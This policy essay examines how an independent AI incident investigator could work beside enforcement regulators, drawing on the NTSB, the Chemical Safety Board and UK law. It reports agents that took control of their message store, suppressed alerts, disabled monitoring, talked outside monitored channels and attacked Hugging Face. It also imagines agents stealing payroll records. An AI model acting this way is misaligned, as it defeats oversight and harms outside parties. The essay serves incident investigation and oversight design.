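METR has proposed two kinds of inquiry after a serious incident, according to The Decoder. One would establish which models were involved, what conditions and safeguards they operated under, and whether they deceived people or colluded. The other would look for root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

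Those questions, and the gaps METR found in its own evidence, suggest what a developer should keep:

- **The exact version of the model.** Investigators need to be able to run it under controlled conditions as well as know that it exists.
- **Complete transcripts, including the model's written reasoning.** METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset.
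- **The time of every action.** METR's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so it had to reconstruct the order of events.
- **Instructions, settings and safeguards.** Without these, nobody can reproduce the test or tell which protections were on.
- **Messages between agents.** Some of the agents at OpenAI also communicated outside the main channel, so a copy of that channel alone is incomplete.
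- **Training records.** These can show whether the developer rewarded the behaviour, and METR's inquiry did not cover them.

A developer also has to store this evidence where its agents cannot reach it. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

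Containment can destroy evidence too. After the attack, OpenAI removed accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the systems they had compromised. It had to do this quickly, but investigators can no longer examine those systems unless somebody copied them first. Article 73 requires a provider investigating a high-risk system to tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

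## How to design oversight so that enforcement and learning coexist

No law assigned the Hugging Face attack to an independent investigator, so lawmakers who want one for AI still have to decide how it should work alongside enforcement regulators. Transport and the chemical industry offer several models, which differ mainly in who can dismiss the investigators, what they may tell a regulator, and whether anyone has to respond to their findings.

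### Models to copy

| Arrangement | Independence | Information flow | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, beside NHTSA | Separate board, but a court has ruled that the President may dismiss its members | Publishes the factual record, which NHTSA can use | Transportation Secretary must reply within 90 days |
| NASA's reporting system, beside the FAA | NASA cannot punish pilots, but the FAA pays for the system | NASA removes names before passing anything on | The FAA decides what to do |
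| UK automated vehicle inspectors, beside the vehicle regulator | The Transport Secretary appoints them | Legal powers to investigate, with separate provisions on the police | Reports and recommendations |
| US Chemical Safety Board, beside the environmental and workplace regulators | Separate board whose members the President appoints | Can demand evidence; damages suits cannot use its findings | Both regulators must reply within 180 days |
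| One body doing both jobs | Has to assess its own rules | Enforcement staff can use everything | Can order changes itself |

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, largely on the NTSB's model, and left penalties to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. The response to the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed how the two roles can complement each other. OSHA, which has only six months to issue citations, fined BP about $21 million that September. The board took two years and traced the explosion to cost-cutting and poor safety management high up in BP. It also criticised OSHA for inspecting too few refineries thoroughly. OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007.

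The board still found deeper causes after the early fine, but its findings were not enough to get the refinery repaired. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in penalties, mostly because BP had not fixed hazards it had agreed to fix in 2005.

A single body would avoid handovers between agencies and give companies only one set of officials to deal with. But it would not guarantee that information reaches the right people. NHTSA's crash investigators had the record of Joshua Brown's hands on the wheel, yet the closing report from the agency's defects office did not mention it. A single body would also have to investigate itself. After Williston, most of the NTSB's new recommendations went to NHTSA and its parent department, and NHTSA probably would not have written all of them itself. When Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974, it gave much the same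 reason, that an accident investigation may have to criticise other agencies.

NASA's reporting system suits events that leave no wreckage or victims, because a pilot can describe a mistake that nobody else noticed. But NASA cannot demand a flight recorder or check most of what pilots tell it, so the system is better at revealing that a problem exists than at explaining a particular event.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes companies responsible for self-driving systems and lets regulators penalise them. It also provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of these vehicles. Section 61 states that it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". Neighbouring sections cover the inspectors' powers, offences of impeding them, the role of the police and the inspectors' reports.

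The inspectors do not appear to have started work. The government's legislation website marks section 61 as "prospective", which means either that it has never come into force or that its wording will change on a date not yet set. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that most of Part 5 of the Act took effect in May 2026, along with a section on traffic data. The provisions on inspectors are in Part 3. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that many other provisions are not yet in force either, and that a government consultation on the new rules ran until 5 March 2026.

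The Transport Secretary will appoint the inspectors and is also responsible for authorising the vehicles they investigate, so their independence will depend partly on custom. This need not compromise them, since Britain's air accident investigators also work inside the transport department and often criticise its regulators.

### What an investigator may tell a regulator

There is a good case for letting investigators share everything they learn with regulators. A regulator that knows why an engineer ignored an alert can write a better order, and a victim may reasonably object if one public body withholds something another needs to know. But people will tell investigators less if it can be passed on. Danish pilots filed half as many reports after the law made their reports public.

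The usual compromise is to share physical and electronic evidence but protect what people tell investigators, along with the investigators' working opinions. The EU's aviation regulation does this, and the High Court in London made a similar distinction after a vintage jet crashed onto a road at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people. Sussex Police wanted the air accident investigators' material, and the court released cockpit camera footage but not the pilot's statements to investigators or the results of their tests. The judges thought releasing the statements would discourage people from speaking to investigators in future.

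This compromise leaves one awkward case. Suppose an engineer tells an investigator that she saw an alert before an AI incident and let the test continue. The investigator then finds the alert in the company's logs. The log existed before the interview, so it is a raw fact, but the regulator might never have found it without the interview. A strict rule would withhold the log as well as the interview.

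In an invented example, the regulator has a 60 percent chance of finding the log without help. The engineer is 20 percent likely to mention the alert to a regulator, 70 percent likely to mention it to an investigator who must withhold everything that results from the interview, and 50 percent likely to mention it to an investigator who may pass on the log but not the conversation. If the regulator's search and the engineer's decision are independent, the chance that somebody learns of the alert when the regulator does the interview is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8), or 68 percent. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

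| Rule | Somebody learns of the alert | The regulator can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator interviews the engineer | 68% | 68% |
| The investigator keeps back the interview and the log | 88% | 60% |
| The investigator keeps back the interview but shares the log | 80% | 80% |

Sharing the log is better for enforcement here than letting the regulator do the interview, as long as the log survives and the engineer is more willing to talk to the investigator than to the regulator. The strict rule produces the most learning, but the regulator loses some cases as a result.

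Better records make the choice of interview rule matter less. If the regulator would find the log 95 percent of the time anyway, the chance that somebody learns of the alert is between 96 and 98.5 percent under all three rules. A duty to keep complete logs may therefore do more good than a perfect interview rule. Logs rarely record why someone made a decision, though, so investigators would still need people to talk.

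An investigator who discovers an immediate danger should have to describe it to the regulator, whatever the rule on interviews. The warning need not identify who revealed the danger, though in a team of five engineers the regulator might be able to guess.

### Who holds the evidence when someone suspects a crime

Police have good reasons to examine the evidence first. They may have to prove in court that nobody tampered with it, and a suspect may destroy whatever they leave behind. A safety investigator can reply that most accidents are not crimes, and that the same failure could happen again while everyone waits for a trial.

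The Chemical Safety Board lost this argument in West, Texas, where a fire at a fertiliser plant led to an explosion that killed 15 people in April 2013. Federal agents treated the site as a possible crime scene. The board's chairman complained that they had kept his investigators away for weeks and had irreversibly altered the site. In 2016 the agents announced that someone had started the fire deliberately. The board's report, published earlier that year, did not establish how the fire began, but it discussed at length how the plant stored its ammonium nitrate.

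EU aviation law prevents some of these disputes by leaving the flight recorders with the safety investigator. In American practice, however, the police or the FBI take the lead once a disaster turns out to be criminal.

Digital evidence should be easier to share than physical evidence, because a developer can give both agencies the same logs and the same version of a model. Each agency can check its copy with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters them. But systems that are still running change as staff contain an attack, so somebody has to copy them early. The order of interviews also matters. If the police interview an engineer first, a lawyer will probably advise her to say nothing to anyone. Letting the safety investigator speak to her first, with her statement protected, would avoid that, but prosecutors might worry that she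 could use the interview to rehearse her story.

### Replies and concealment

If companies had the Transportation Secretary's duty to answer the NTSB within 90 days, Tesla could not lawfully have stayed silent for years. But a company could easily meet the deadline with an empty letter, or with a hurried refusal that it then feels bound to defend, and some recommendations take longer than 90 days to assess. A two-stage duty would help. The company would have to say within 90 days whether it accepted the recommendation, rejected it or needed more time, and publish its reasons and a date for any further answer. A regulator that rejected a recommendation could also be required to explain why to the legislature.

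People who conceal evidence should lose protection, because protection exists to obtain information and concealment defeats that purpose. But this exception may also frighten people who have only made mistakes. A rule that gave companies a week to correct a report would have protected Cruise over its first report on the San Francisco crash, if that report was just rushed, but not over its second.

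The law also has to say who can lose protection. If executives delete a log, the engineer who tells an investigator about it should keep her protection, or she will have a reason to help hide the deletion. Someone other than the investigator should decide whether concealment was deliberate, because that is a finding of fault. A judge could do it, as American judges do when they decide whether a litigant may use a cockpit recording.

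### Who appoints investigators, and who pays

For most of the NTSB's history, its members had little reason to fear dismissal because a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the board's vice chair, in a short email that gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown sued. While his case was pending, the Senate voted 50 to 45 to confirm the airline executive John DeLeeuw to Brown's seat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026).

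Trump fired Todd Inman, a Republican member of the NTSB, in March 2026. The White House cited reports of drinking at work, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations, as Funk (2026) reported in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*. If the allegations were true, the old rule would probably have allowed his removal. The rule was valuable because it required a president to have a reason that a court could examine.

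The U.S. Supreme Court removed most such protections on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices held that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies for penalties. The court reasoned that officials who use the President's executive power must answer to the President, who answers to the voters.

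On the same day, the court ruled more narrowly that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before firing her for cause, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026).

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court seemed to leave some room for a body like the NTSB. It said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Brown's lawyers had already argued in Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2025) that the board has no substantial executive power and that Congress may protect its members.

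Judge Dabney Friedrich disagreed. According to the Clearinghouse, she dismissed Brown's case on 31 October 2026, holding that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress cannot shield them from removal. A higher court could still rule differently. Her conclusion can be reconciled with the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Joshi* that the board's accident reports have no legal consequences, because those reports are only part of its work. The board can also issue subpoenas, and it decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. A new AI investigator that only gathered and published facts might have a better claim to protection from removal, though no court has tested the idea.

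For now, the president can dismiss at will both the members of the NTSB and the Transportation Secretary they criticise. A president is a poor judge of why a car failed to brake, and has an obvious interest in how the board describes the administration's own regulators. There is a reasonable argument for presidential control, since it makes an elected official responsible for a board whose accident findings no court reviews, but an independent panel to review new evidence would be a better remedy for the board's mistakes.

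The dismissals have not visibly softened the board's findings. On 31 March 2026, a few weeks after Inman's removal, the board blamed weaknesses in Ford's BlueCruise, and a member attacked NHTSA's leadership at the same meeting. Pressure might have less visible effects, such as cases the board declines to take or recommendations it never drafts.

Vacancies are a more immediate problem. The board is supposed to have three members from the president's party and two from the other. Funk reported that after DeLeeuw's arrival it would have two from each. In August, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that Michael Graham's departure would leave three members unless another took office before 2 October. Three is the board's quorum, so one more vacancy would then stop it from adopting a probable cause.

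Lawmakers could design a new investigator to withstand some of this. They could require career staff to publish factual reports by a fixed date, even if the board has no quorum. A state could also create its own investigator, because *Slaughter* concerns the US President's powers, not those of governors. California is an obvious candidate because many AI developers are based there, but it might have trouble obtaining evidence from companies and agencies elsewhere.

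Control over funding can threaten investigators' independence as effectively as the power to dismiss them. The Trump administration's budget for 2026 proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board by ending its funding. Congress can refuse such a request, but investigators who need a new appropriation every year have to worry about offending the people who vote on it. A levy on AI developers would provide steadier funding. Companies would then be funding their own investigator, so the law would have to set the rate and require every developer to pay it, regardless of the investigator's findings. Accepting free use of a company's models, as METR did from OpenAI, would be harder to defend for a permanent body.

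### Proposals for AI

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed an NTSB for algorithms in the 2010s, which he called a National Algorithms Safety Board. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts, to study major hacks.

Encouragingly, that board reported in 2024 that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. But it could not subpoena anyone, so it depended on companies' cooperation, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it studied. It also rested on an executive order instead of a statute, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. An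 AI incident board would need the power to demand records and its own statute, without which it could end just as abruptly.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommending a system for reporting harm that AI causes after its release. They suggested that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks it revealed, perhaps without new AI-specific powers, and that gaps in those regulators' authority would become easier to see. Relying on existing regulators is cheaper and quicker than founding an agency, and it gives the reports to people who can act on them, but those people can also punish the company that filed the reports. Bommasani and colleagues separately recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, which would help to obtain information that companies would rather withhold.

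According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version had tied safety incidents to thresholds of critical harm, set at death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Under the final definition, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside the law, for the same reasons as in California. The law gives oversight to an office within the state's financial regulator and enforcement to the attorney general, but it does not create an independent investigator.

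Near misses are the largest gap. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A law that only requires companies to preserve and submit machine records would miss much of what staff and customers notice.

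An AI board could not investigate everything. OpenAI alone told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the NTSB, with about 400 staff, investigates only a small fraction of the country's road crashes. A sensible division of work would send near misses to a protected reporting channel and let the board choose a few serious or revealing cases each year. The channel's staff could tell the board when several companies reported similar events, such as agents breaking rules when given impossible tasks.

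The two parts would have to agree on how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and where an incident begins and ends when the same model runs in many places. A board looking for causes would probably treat 700 agents attacking one company as one case, while a prosecutor counting violations might prefer a larger number.

### One incident under two designs

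Suppose a developer is testing AI agents on office tasks. On 1 March a monitoring system warns that an agent has contacted an outside server. The engineer on call has seen dozens of false alarms that week and lets the test continue. On 15 March the agents break into a payroll company and copy 40,000 people's records. Nobody is hurt, and the developer discovers the theft the next day.

Under the first design, one regulator receives reports, investigates and imposes fines. Under the second, a separate investigator works alongside the regulator. The investigator shares records but keeps interviews confidential, and anyone who receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days.

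| Time after discovery | One regulator | Investigator and regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The regulator receives a short report that the developer's lawyers have checked. It can order the developer to stop the tests. | Both bodies receive the same report. The regulator can stop the tests, and the investigator orders the developer to preserve the model, logs and messages. |
| Day 5 | The engineer attends an interview with a lawyer and answers only what the regulator asks. The regulator can use every word against her or the company. | The engineer tells the investigator about the alert and the false alarms. The investigator can use this in its analysis but cannot pass on what she said. |
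| Day 8 | The regulator searches the logs and may or may not find the alert. | The investigator finds the alert and shares the log. The regulator can now use it as evidence. |
| Day 20 | The regulator can warn other developers, but has agreed to keep the company's technical details confidential. | The investigator warns other developers that the monitoring product produces too many false alarms. |
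| Day 150 | The developer pays a fine and agrees to improve its monitoring. The case closes. | The regulator fines the developer for ignoring the alert, relying on the log and its own interviews. The investigation continues. |
| Day 400 | Nothing further. | The investigator publishes its findings. It blames understaffing and false alarms, and notes that the regulator had no rule on how to handle alerts. |
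| Day 490 | Nothing further. | The developer, the maker of the monitoring product and the regulator have all published replies. |

The single regulator finishes much sooner, and if it finds the alert it may impose the same fine. A good regulator might also publish a full account. But it has little reason to ask whether its own rules were adequate, and the false alarms may never come up, because only the engineer thought they mattered.

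The second design is more burdensome. The developer has to deal with two sets of officials, and its engineer may face two interviews. The regulator also has to build its case without knowing what she told the investigator. If the regulator questions her too early, she may refuse to speak to either body, so the two would need to agree on the order of interviews in the first few days.

Now suppose a manager deletes the alert on 16 March, before anyone has asked for the logs. Under the first design, the engineer is probably the only person outside management who knows, and telling the regulator would expose her own mistake. Under the second, she can safely tell the investigator, but the investigator has no log to share and cannot repeat what she said. Without an exception for concealment, the manager would benefit from a rule meant to protect the engineer. The investigator therefore needs a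 way to take the matter to a judge in private. The judge could tell the regulator that someone had deleted a record and order a search of the developer's backups, while still barring the regulator from using the engineer's account against her.
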